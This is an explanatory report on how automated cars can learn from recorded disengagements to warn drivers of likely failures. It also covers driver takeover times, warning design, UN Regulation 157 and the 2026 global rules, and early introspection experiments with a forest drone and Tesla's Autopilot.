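# Learning from deployed vehicles where automated driving becomes unsafe, and warning the driver in advance

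## How a car learns from its own failures to warn its driver

Failure prediction for automated driving uses a driving system's recorded failures to warn of the next one. Engineers collect these failures, train a second model on them, and run that model in the car alongside the driving system. Suppose a car is driving itself towards a city junction, where it has to turn left across oncoming traffic. At similar turns, cars with the same software have edged out and stopped halfway, and a person had to take the wheel. The second model compares the last few seconds of speed, steering and camera images with those earlier cases, finds a close match, and warns the driver while the junction is still a hundred metres away.

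The left turn is a realistic example. In his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) found that the strongest left turns occurred in the recordings that ended in failure. He notes that left turns at German junctions are much more complex than right turns.

### Levels, domains and disengagements

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where a person drives unaided, to 5, where the car drives itself anywhere. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (BMW Group, 2023) describes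 a system offered to customers that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and turn their attention elsewhere for a while, at up to 60 km/h.

The set conditions are called the operational design domain, and they cover the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic for which the makers designed the system. BMW's domain was narrow. Besides the speed limit, BMWBlog lists construction zones, toll plazas, rain and wintry weather below 3 °C as conditions in which the function would not work. Reaching the edge of the domain is one reason to hand back control, and it is fairly easy to foresee with a map or a thermometer. Failures inside the domain, where the system should work but occasionally does not, are harder to foresee.

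A disengagement is the end of automated driving, and either the system or the driver can initiate it. The system disengages automatically when one of its safety requirements fails; Kuhn's examples are a minimum distance to other vehicles, a minimum confidence in detected objects and a minimum quality of sensor input. The driver disengages it manually by taking the controls. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calls the system's disengagements passive and the driver's active. Kuhn regards manual disengagements as more safety-critical, because in those scenes the car would have driven on and only a person saw that something was wrong.

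### The learning loop

The loop begins with ordinary test driving, in which a development car drives itself on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel. The car records camera images, its speed, steering and planned path. After a disengagement, engineers extract the recording from just before it. Kuhn used the last ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres. He reasoned that further back, the scene could be quite different and the obstacle still far away. For comparison, he randomly selected the same number of ten-second recordings from uneventful driving.

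Every stretch is then labeled a failure if it ended in a disengagement, or a success otherwise. The stretches go into a central store, and engineers use them to train the failure predictor, a model that takes in a few seconds of current data and estimates the chance, from 0 to 1, that the driving system will soon fail. Central storage matters because any single car rarely fails. TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* describes a scheme in which every vehicle can learn from the entire fleet's recordings, so a car can warn of a kind of junction where it has never failed itself.

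The predictor needs no access to the inside of the driving system. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used only data that an observer could record from the car. A separate model is worth training even though many driving models already output a confidence score, because that score can be high when the driving model is wrong. A failure in the recordings counts as a failure whatever the score was at the time.

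Every car receives the trained predictor and runs it continuously, ten times a second in Kuhn's design. When the predictor's estimate passes a threshold, the car issues a warning or a takeover request, which is a signal for the driver to resume control. The cars keep recording, and the next round of training includes the disengagements that the predictor missed.

When a driver heeds a warning and takes over early, the recording no longer shows whether the system would have failed. The more readily drivers respond, the less useful new recordings are for training the predictor. An operator could avoid this problem by running the predictor without warnings in part of the fleet. Updating the driving software also causes a problem, because the stored failures come from the old version. Kuhn's results do not cover these problems, since they come from recordings of six months of BMW test drives,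 with 2,549 disengagements, in which drivers did not hear the predictor's warnings.

Kuhn credits the idea to Daftry and colleagues, who flew a drone through a forest and trained a model to distinguish video recorded before crashes from video of clean flights. They called the approach introspection. With the model, the drone could reject images on which it would probably fail, and it flew on its own for much longer.

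Learning from past failures works only if failures repeat. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) conjecture in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that failures do not occur at random, and may be more likely in heavy traffic, at complex intersections and in bad weather or light. This should hold better for some causes than for others. Two of Kuhn's examples should recur often enough to leave a pattern. A driving model trained on bicycles and cars only separately may misread a bicycle on the roof of a car, and raindrops on the lens can make any model fail. But an animal on the motorway, if the training data contained none, may appear only once, so past failures are of little help in predicting that kind of failure.

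### A free label, and a noisy one

Labeling training data usually costs money because people have to mark what each recording shows. Kuhn argues that the labels here add no cost, because test drives need a safety driver anyway and each intervention by that driver labels a scene as a failure. The drives take months, however, and he concedes that a project without a fleet like BMW's could find it difficult to collect as much data.

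The label is ambiguous because people take the wheel for many reasons. Companies that test automated cars in California must report their disengagements, and researchers have studied those reports for years. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites one analysis in which test drivers initiated 80% of the disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution because they did not trust the car enough. It also cites a study that found one accident per 178 disengagements. A driver may feel uncomfortable because the car is about to hit something or simply because they dislike the way it brakes, and the label alone does not distinguish between these cases.

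*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) covers more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 California reports. The text of these reports is often ambiguous because each company gives a different amount of detail, so the researchers turned to public videos of road tests to see what had happened.

The opposite error also occurs when the system drives badly and nobody steps in, so the stretch enters the training set as a success. This may get worse as the technology improves, because improving learned driving functions most likely reduces drivers' ability to disengage when they need to, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Kuhn writes that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash, but crashes are so rare that disengagements are the closest substitute for safety-critical failures that test drives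 supply.

### What a predictor predicts, and how far ahead

With labels like these, it matters what exactly a model predicts. There are three possible targets, and they are easy to mix up.

One is system failure, the chance that the driving system itself will go wrong. At the left turn, failure would mean stopping across the oncoming lane if nobody stepped in. Predicting system failure requires a measure of how wrong the system is, and Hecker and colleagues used the difference between the manoeuvre their driving model proposed and the one a human driver had made on the same road.

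Driver intervention differs from system failure because it depends on the driver. A nervous driver may take over during a turn that the system would have completed, while a tired driver may not step in when the system handles a turn badly. A model trained on manual disengagements therefore learns to predict interventions, and its predictions reflect the habits of the drivers in its data. Kuhn's labels combine interventions with system failures, since he counts both manual and automatic disengagements as failures of the system.

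Unsafe conditions are circumstances in which failure is likely, though it may not happen on a particular drive. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a simulation in which researchers ran the driving software openpilot through ten-second traffic scenes and counted a failure whenever a collision was less than 0.1 seconds away. This happened in roughly one scene in 10,000, or once in 1,250 miles. The failures fell into groups, some in sunlight and others in rain, with low or high relative speeds between the vehicles. Descriptions like these can help a manufacturer decide where not to offer automated driving, but they are not enough to time an alarm.

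How far ahead a car can warn its driver depends on where the information comes from. Sensors give seconds of warning. The longest lead time Kuhn reports is seven seconds, or about 100 metres at 50 km/h. The planned route gives tens of seconds, because it includes a left turn long before a camera can see it. At 50 km/h, a turn 400 metres away is about half a minute off. Maps and weather reports give minutes. For a car with limits like those of BMW's system, a rain front ten kilometres down the motorway means that automated driving will end in about ten minutes, and there is little reason to delay the warning.

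However, the further ahead the car predicts, the less detail it has. Half a minute before the turn, it can tell from the route that the junction is difficult, but not that a van will block the view. Ten minutes before, it has only the forecast. Long-range prediction therefore suits unsafe conditions, while predicting that the system is about to fail, or that the driver is about to step in, has to rely mostly on what the sensors detect in the last few seconds.

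### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose engineers test a failure predictor on 10,000 ten-second stretches of ordinary driving, about 28 hours, and 20 of them end in a disengagement. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Ended in a disengagement | Uneventful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 998 | 1,014 |
| No warning | 4 | 8,982 | 8,986 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of disengagements that the predictor flagged, 16 out of 20 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of uneventful stretches that it flagged, 998 out of 9,980 or 10%. The base rate is how often disengagements occur in ordinary driving, here in 20 out of 10,000 stretches or 0.2%.

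An 80% detection rate with 10% false positives sounds respectable. From the driver's seat it would be unbearable: some 36 warnings an hour, of which one in 63 is right. The low base rate does the damage. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then the share of warnings that are right is

d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)),

which comes to 1.6% here. Put the same predictor on a test set in which half the stretches end in a disengagement, and the formula gives 89%. Kuhn's test set has this even split, so his figures need converting before they say anything about an hour on the road. Plain accuracy, the share of all stretches that the predictor gets right, misleads in the opposite direction. The predictor in the table scores 90%, and one that never warned at all would score 99.8%.

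The counts also depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the predictor catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under this curve is the AUROC. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure stretch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uneventful stretch.

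The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is a fair way to compare two predictors on the same data but a poor guide to whether a driver could tolerate either. The part of the curve that matters to the driver is the far left, where false positives are very rare. If a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 50%, the same 28 hours would produce about ten correct warnings and ten false ones. A driver might accept that, but half of the disengagements would come with no warning.

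### Who would get such a warning in late 2026

Level 3 drivers are the obvious users of an early warning, since they may be reading when trouble starts. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which inattentive drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. But in Germany, the two makers that sold Level 3 cars have withdrawn from the technology. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in 2024 and planned to discontinue it with the 7 Series facelift of April 2026. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports this, citing the trade paper Automobilwoche, while heise online's *Autonomous Driving* attributes the news to a company spokesperson. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to be profitable, according to S&P Global, which puts the price of such systems at €6,000 to €7,000. He did not rule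 out a later attempt.

Mercedes was the first of the two companies to pause Level 3, leaving Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class (electrive, *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance*, 2026). Mercedes representatives confirmed the change for the American market to WardsAuto and said that engineers were working on a later Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, from autumn 2026, reports that both companies are still out of Level 3 for the time being.

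Other carmakers are developing eyes-off systems. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea, relaying a Reuters analysis from early 2026, reports that Ford announced one for affordable electric cars from 2028, and that General Motors plans one for the Cadillac Escalade IQ by the same year, for use on 600,000 miles of mapped highway. China has approved its first Level 3 cars for public roads, from Changan and BAIC. Many in the industry doubt that the investment will pay off. Reuters cites a McKinsey estimate that developing an eyes-off system costs up to $1.5 billion, nearly twice as much as a Level 2 system, and lists the handover from car to driver among the unsolved safety problems.

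Meanwhile, Level 2 is spreading, mostly as Level 2+, a trade name for hands-free motorway driving and similar functions. S&P Global expects it to grow much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030, largely because the driver stays liable and the hardware costs less. BMW's current motorway assistant works hands-free at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of the Level 3 system BMW dropped.

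For the next few years, most of the cars that could record a failure or warn their driver of one will be Level 2. Their drivers should already be watching the road, so a few seconds' warning might be enough for them to get their hands back on the wheel. A Level 3 driver would first have to look up and work out what is happening. Level 2 drivers would also see each time a warning was not followed by a failure.

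## How much warning drivers need and how much the rules demand

The same few seconds of warning can be plenty for one driver and useless for another. The safety margin puts a number on the difference. It is the time a driver has left after resuming control:

margin = warning lead time − takeover time

At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second, so a warning seven seconds ahead reaches the driver about 253 metres before the hazard, and a warning ten seconds ahead about 361 metres. If the driver takes four seconds to resume control, the car travels 144 metres of that distance in the meantime.

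The margin has to be well above zero because the driver still needs time to brake or steer. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a) metres, so stopping short of a stationary obstacle requires a margin of at least v/(2a) seconds. Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s², so the minimum margin at 130 km/h is about 2.3 seconds. With seven seconds of warning, the driver would have to be in control within 4.7 seconds.

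### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from simulators, because it would be too dangerous to test drivers who are reading with real obstacles at motorway speed. In the best-known experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues at TUM (2013) put 32 people in a simulated automated car, gave them something else to do, and asked them to take over either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided faster but drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more.

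*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes seven seconds as a widely recognised transition time and lists several later experiments that adopted it. But Gold's team compared only five and seven seconds, and the better results at seven do not show that seven is enough.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) were prompted to take over at their own pace, with no hazard ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when they had only been watching the road, with a median of about 4.6, and between 3.2 and 21 seconds when they had been reading, with a median of about 6.1. At 130 km/h, a driver who took 6.1 seconds to respond to a seven-second warning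 would have about 33 metres left before the hazard. The same drivers would presumably respond faster if they saw a lorry across the road, so these times are closer to a comfortable pace than to the fastest they can manage.

Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in a meta-analysis. Liang reports that the takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow ones. According to *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021), times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when the driver was not busy with something like a handheld device, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. *DeepTake* also describes the 19.79 seconds as an average from an experiment in which drivers responded to a countdown. Some of those drivers must have taken longer than 20 seconds, though a countdown gives people little reason to rush.

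Takeover times measured on real roads have been much shorter. Liang cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in California field tests by four manufacturers, where the times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Because test drivers are paid to watch the road, their times are a fair guide for an alert Level 2 driver but a poor one for somebody answering email in a Level 3 car.

Averages are of limited use for choosing a lead time because the slowest drivers are the ones most likely to run out of time. If a car allows exactly the median takeover time, half its drivers are still not in control when they reach the hazard. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, cite earlier work in which conditions that barely changed the typical reaction time had a large effect on the slowest reactions.

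### Estimating takeover time for one driver

Takeover times vary widely, so one option is to estimate the current driver's. Pakdamanian and colleagues trained neural networks to do this in a simulator, using a questionnaire and recordings of eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and vehicle data from the ten seconds before each takeover request. Their participants talked, used a phone, read or solved arithmetic problems. The networks predicted whether a driver would respond at all with 96% accuracy. They also sorted takeover time and takeover quality into three classes each, with 93% and 83% accuracy respectively.

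One proposal is to compare the predicted takeover time with the time the car has available, and tell the driver to put the phone away when the predicted takeover time is longer. This is the margin formula with a live estimate of the driver's takeover time. A failure predictor could supply the time available.

For *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 32 people play Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. Measurements from the 9 to 14 seconds before a takeover best predicted how well it would go, and predictions were most accurate at 11 seconds. Skin conductance was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate. A car would therefore have to monitor the driver continuously to have these data when it requests a takeover. The participants were 26 years old on average, so the same model may not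 work for drivers of 70.

Liang wants carmakers to replace the fixed allowance with an "adaptive time budget" that varies with the driver and the situation. The time budget is how long the car gives the driver to take over, as distinct from how long the driver turns out to need. In her dissertation, she predicts takeover time from drivers' characteristics and spare mental capacity, and another chapter covers the buffer to add and how drivers would prefer to divide it. She restricts the approach to planned takeovers of low urgency, where the car knows early enough that it will need the driver. It does not apply when a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, because the car then has no time budget to adjust.

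*Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning these time budgets from stored takeovers, much as a failure predictor learns from stored failures. For each new request, the car would look up earlier takeovers with a similar driver, activity and traffic, pick the one that went best, and reuse its budget. It would then adjust the stored budget by the difference between the new takeover time and the old one. For example, if the earlier driver had an eight-second budget and took over in three seconds, and the new driver took five, the stored budget would rise to ten seconds.

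The scheme is still under development, and its default time budget needs fixing. When the car finds no similar case, it falls back on four seconds, which the proposal describes as conservative and attributes to UN Regulation 157. Under the regulation, the car must intensify its request within four seconds but wait at least ten before it starts to stop on its own. A four-second default would give drivers the least time in the situations for which the car has the least information.

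### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know there is a car in the blind spot. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver resumes control, so it is a poor measure of how much of the scene the driver has understood. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite work in which takeover time and quality appeared to be independent. They attribute the lack of agreement on this point to the different time budgets that studies allow.

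Han and colleagues tested a remedy on 12 drivers. While the drivers were taking over, a red box appeared around the side mirror for four seconds whenever another vehicle was about to enter the blind spot. Drivers were less likely to collide with this second hazard when the box appeared. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that drivers benefit from being shown where a hazard is, which a bare "take over" warning leaves out. To support such a warning, a failure predictor would have to identify where the trouble lies as well as detect that something is wrong.

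Steering takes longer still to settle. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to hold a stable course, which matches the 40 seconds that Kuhn cites. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. This does not mean that warnings have to come 40 seconds ahead, because the unsteady period began only once drivers had the wheel. Merat's team compared automation that switched off at regular intervals with automation that switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. After about ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the switch had come at a regular, predictable time, and they also kept their eyes more consistently on the centre of the road.

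### Whether an earlier warning is better

Drivers take over more slowly when the situation is less urgent, so an extra second of lead time adds less than a second of margin, the time left before a collision when the driver responds. Mole and colleagues review this evidence and conclude that an earlier request still leaves drivers with more margin. Suppose that raising the lead time from five to seven seconds raises the takeover time from two seconds to three. The two extra seconds of lead time then add only one second of margin, which grows from three seconds to four.

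Gold's experiment also supports the earlier warning, because the drivers given seven seconds made better use of the road around them. The case for warning earlier is therefore strong for lead times of five to ten seconds.

Liang warns that giving drivers far more time than they need can also be risky, particularly when they cannot yet see the reason for the request. For example, a driver may get a correct warning half a minute before a bend. If the road looks fine and nothing happens for a while, the driver may conclude that it was a false alarm and pay less attention.

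False alarms become more likely the further ahead a predictor looks. Pakdamanian and colleagues note that frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress. In a laboratory experiment on alarms in general, James Bliss and colleagues (1995) found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If drivers did the same, they would ignore about half the warnings from a system that is right half the time, and nearly all the warnings from one that is right once in 63 times.

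Splitting the warning in two is one way to warn drivers early without demanding too much of them. Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car issued a monitoring request, which asked the driver only to watch the road. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have reached them. The same drivers also used a car that gave only the takeover request, at the same point.

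Drivers looked up when they heard the monitoring request, then responded faster to the takeover request and kept a longer time to collision. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the car, even though the monitoring request did not always lead to a takeover. A false monitoring request interrupts the driver's reading for a few seconds, which people seem to forgive more easily than a needless order to take the wheel.

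In a third drive, the car gave the monitoring request and then failed to give the takeover request. Drivers responded later, and with less time to spare, than when the car gave both. They had been told to watch the road and were watching it, yet some waited for the takeover request. Drivers are likely to develop this habit with any warning system that works well most of the time.

Another option is a display that continuously shows how reliable the automation is at that moment. In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) compared such a display with a takeover request six seconds before a failure. Some failures in her simulator had visible causes and others did not. When a failure was foreseeable, drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and were more aware of the situation. In these cases they also appeared to take over sooner and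 better with the display than with the request. Having either the display or the request was better than having neither.

The display suits a failure predictor because the car could show the estimated probability of failure rising from 2% to 15% without needing a threshold for sounding an alarm. But a display works only if the driver looks at it, so it suits Level 2 better than Level 3.

These experiments support warning drivers early that trouble is possible, and ordering them to take over only when trouble is fairly certain. All of them were simulator studies, and participants met more failures in an hour or two than an owner might see in months. The studies can't show how drivers would respond to monitoring requests after receiving a couple of hundred of them.

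### Failures without a warning

In a silent failure, the automated driving system makes an error without warning the driver, usually because it has not detected the error. The driver has to spot the error and correct it. Failure prediction is meant for exactly these cases, so it matters how drivers cope without it.

In an experiment by Mole and colleagues, a simulated car followed a bend with a radius of 80 metres. At some point in each 15-second trial, the researchers introduced a constant steering error, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. The errors ranged from negligible to large enough to need rapid action. With one of them, the car would have left its lane 4.7 seconds after the failure if the driver had done nothing. Drivers were told to keep the car on the road, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. In some blocks of trials, they also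 had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken ones, which occupied their minds but left their eyes free.

Both the size of the error and the listening task affected how quickly drivers responded. The researchers used the results to model response times, including variation between drivers and within each driver. When applied to plausible failures on real roads, the model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. The drivers in the study knew that failures were coming and had nothing to look at but the road.

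In earlier laboratory studies cited by Mole and colleagues, drivers reacted to silent failures within one or two seconds when the need to steer was obvious, though their steering took considerably longer to settle. Gentle failures are harder to notice, and drivers react to them more slowly and less consistently. A car that drifts slowly towards the kerb may therefore get further off course before the driver corrects it than one that swerves suddenly.

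A predictor that detects 80% of failures would give the driver no warning of the other 20%, and Lu's third drive suggests that a driver used to good warnings may handle those failures worse than before. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the benefit of the warnings.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rule for Level 3 cars on motorways is UN Regulation 157. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists that have a physical barrier between the two directions. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised it to 130 km/h.

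The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and its timing depends on whether the event that requires it is planned. For a planned event, which is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route, the car must issue the demand early enough to come to a standstill before the event if the driver never responds. An unplanned event is "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening", such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, and the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects one.

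After the demand, the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it normally may not stop. It must escalate the demand within four seconds. If the driver has still not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre ("minimum risk" in the regulation), but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If the system or the vehicle fails severely, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

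The text doesn't specify a lead time in seconds for planned events, but these values imply one. If the car holds its speed v (in metres per second) for ten seconds and then brakes to a stop at a steady 4 m/s², it needs a lead time of 10 + v/4 seconds and a distance of 10v + v²/8 metres.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total distance | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
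| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

A driver who approaches a planned event at 130 km/h thus gets about 19 seconds, close to the slowest average in Zhang's meta-analysis. Gentler braking would give the driver more time.

For unplanned events, the rules do not guarantee the driver enough warning. The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, but it may reach the hazard sooner. The original text of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) required a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres. At 60 km/h, the car covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, so if it first detects an obstacle at that range, it will get there long before the ten seconds are over and before many drivers have looked up. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle the situation itself, with an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.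 This works as long as the system recognises the danger. If it misreads the scene and detects nothing, it will neither ask the driver to take over nor brake.

The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable by this test, the car issues a warning, followed by a transition demand if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds. Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep could travel for about 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car starts to stop, though the car may act sooner.

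A driver absorbed in a film would probably count as available, because they still blink and move their head. The standard is higher at the handover. When a driver responds to a demand to take over by taking hold of the wheel, under the 2021 text the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. It can do this by checking that the driver's gaze is mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or that their head is turned towards the driving task. However, a driver who has just looked up would pass this check without yet knowing what is on the road.

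### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (AFP) explains that the forum voted twice on identical sets of rules because they fall under two international agreements with different members. The United States, Canada and China were among the countries that backed the rules under one of these agreements, which does not oblige members to recognise each other's approvals. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

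GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN regulation as number 185 and includes cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers among the vehicles it covers. The final round of changes, in June, also amended the fallback requirements, which cover what happens when a system can no longer continue driving. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance continuously. The framework excludes assisted systems, so it will not affect Level 2 cars.

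China plans to build on the global rules with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, followed on 4 August and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. The fullest account is 蔺's (2026) Beijing Business Today article, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* ("Level 3 systems must monitor whether the driver can take over").

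The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not to automated parking. A system must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver, and the standard specifies when and how it must resort to a minimal risk strategy. Level 3 cars must also monitor the driver's ability to take over. If manufacturers read "ability" as more than being awake and in the seat, they will need estimates like those Pakdamanian and Han worked on. These would give a car the takeover time it needs to calculate its margin, but the lead time would still depend on how early the car can detect a problem.

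### Turning an unplanned event into a planned one

Whether an event counts as planned or unplanned depends on what information the car has beforehand. Regulation 157 lists roadworks and bad weather as unplanned events, while Liang gives a construction area and severe weather as examples of planned takeovers, since a car can often receive information about them well in advance.

A learned prediction can supply that information. For example, low evening sun may regularly make the lane markings unreadable on a stretch of motorway. At present, a car issues a transition demand when its camera loses the lines, then has to keep driving for at least ten seconds in conditions it cannot handle. If the fleet's recordings show that automated driving often ends there on clear evenings, later cars can carry that prediction from the start of the trip and issue the demand more than 500 metres before the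 stretch. This gives the driver more time and, if the driver does not respond, lets the car complete its minimal risk manoeuvre while its camera can still detect the lines.

Treating an event as planned requires a longer forecast than the car's own sensors have so far provided. At 50 km/h, Kuhn's seven-second prediction falls short of the 13.5 seconds that the same arithmetic gives for a planned event. Regulation 157 does not apply on city streets, so the 13.5 seconds is only a point of comparison. A seven-second prediction still helps because the car can ask the driver to take over sooner, but the event still counts as unplanned. Forecasts from routes, maps and weather reports can reach far enough ahead.

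Predicted failures are also less certain, and the regulation does not let the car withdraw a transition demand if the expected problem goes away, for example because the sun moves behind a cloud. The demand may end only when the driver switches the system off or the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre. If the prediction is false and the driver has dozed off, a car that was driving well would come to a halt on a motorway. Approval authorities would have to decide how probable a failure must be before it counts as known in advance, and the definitions in the regulation give no threshold.

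A monitoring request like Lu's would suit weaker predictions better, though the regulation defines no such intermediate signal. The car can also act on a weak prediction without involving the driver. Regulation 157 already has the system set its maximum speed according to its sensors and the conditions around it. Slowing from 130 to 100 km/h before a doubtful stretch of road would shorten the distance needed for a planned handover from 524 metres to 374. If the prediction was wrong, the passengers would lose a few seconds.

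## Early experiments that compared the system with a second driver

Crashes are too rare to train a failure predictor on, so between 2016 and 2018 three research groups compared the system's output with a second output for the same scene and treated a large difference between the two as a sign of failure. At Carnegie Mellon University, the second output came from a better camera on a drone. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it came from a neural network running beside Tesla's Autopilot, and at ETH Zurich it came from a human driver.

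The systems in these experiments are long out of date, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since trained predictors on real disengagements or looked for signs of trouble inside the driving model.

### Introspection on a forest drone

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) use "introspection" to mean a robot's ability to assess whether it is currently fit to make a decision. They credit the concept in robotics to A. C. Morris, who worked on robots that explore underground spaces. Earlier researchers had judged the reliability of perception software from its output, but Daftry's team trained a second network to recognise input images that the software would handle badly.

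Their drone navigated with a single forward-facing camera. The perception software estimated the distance to the trees, and the planner used these estimates to sort 78 possible flight paths, each five metres long, into clear and blocked. On the training flights the drone also carried a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views, and the team sorted the same paths with its data. Each image's label was the share of paths sorted correctly using the single camera, with the stereo result taken as the truth. If the two matched on 70 of the 78 paths, for example, the label was about 90%. The network learned from these labels, so the drone did not have to hit anything. The team collected 60,000 images with stereo data, in summer and winter.

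In flight, the second network calculated a failure score from 0 to 1 using only the images and the motion between them. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds, without turning, to get a better view. It flew at 1.5 m/s on a light tether and covered about 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash. Some of the images that triggered the manoeuvre on one flight were overexposed, were taken during fast rotations or showed open ground unlike anything in the training data.

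The network was also better at picking out bad images than the perception software's estimate of its own uncertainty. The team repeated the comparison with two other methods of estimating depth. For a method that made large errors, the built-in estimate was little better than chance, while introspection still worked well.

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) applies introspection to robot navigation. Because serious failures are scarce, it splits the task between two models. One learns to detect perception errors, which are common, and the other estimates how likely those errors are to make the robot fail.

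A drone moving at walking pace can act on a score for the image it has just taken. A car at 50 km/h moves nine times as fast and may have to hand control to a person, so its predictor has to identify problems before they occur.

### A second steering network beside Autopilot

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) compared two systems that steered from the same road scene. The first was the original version of Autopilot, a Level 2 system whose software the researchers could not inspect. The second was their own neural network, which turned camera images from the last second into a steering angle. They trained it on selected frames from 420 hours of driving in which Autopilot had steered 16 Teslas.

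To measure disagreement, the researchers limited the steering angles from Autopilot and the network to between −10° and 10° and divided them by 10. They then added up the differences over one second, which at 30 frames per second gives 30 values. If Autopilot steers 2° to the left for a whole second while the network steers 2° to the right, the difference is 4°, or 0.4 after the division, and the sum is 12. That second would count as a disagreement because the threshold was 10, equivalent to an average difference of 3.3°.

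The recordings contained 6,500 disengagements by the driver or Autopilot, about one every four minutes. Many were presumably routine, such as a driver leaving the motorway. The abstract describes the predicted disengagements as ones that human annotators had judged challenging. But the method sections of both the 2017 version and the workshop version, *Arguing Machines* (2019), treat all 6,500 as cases that a human handled better.

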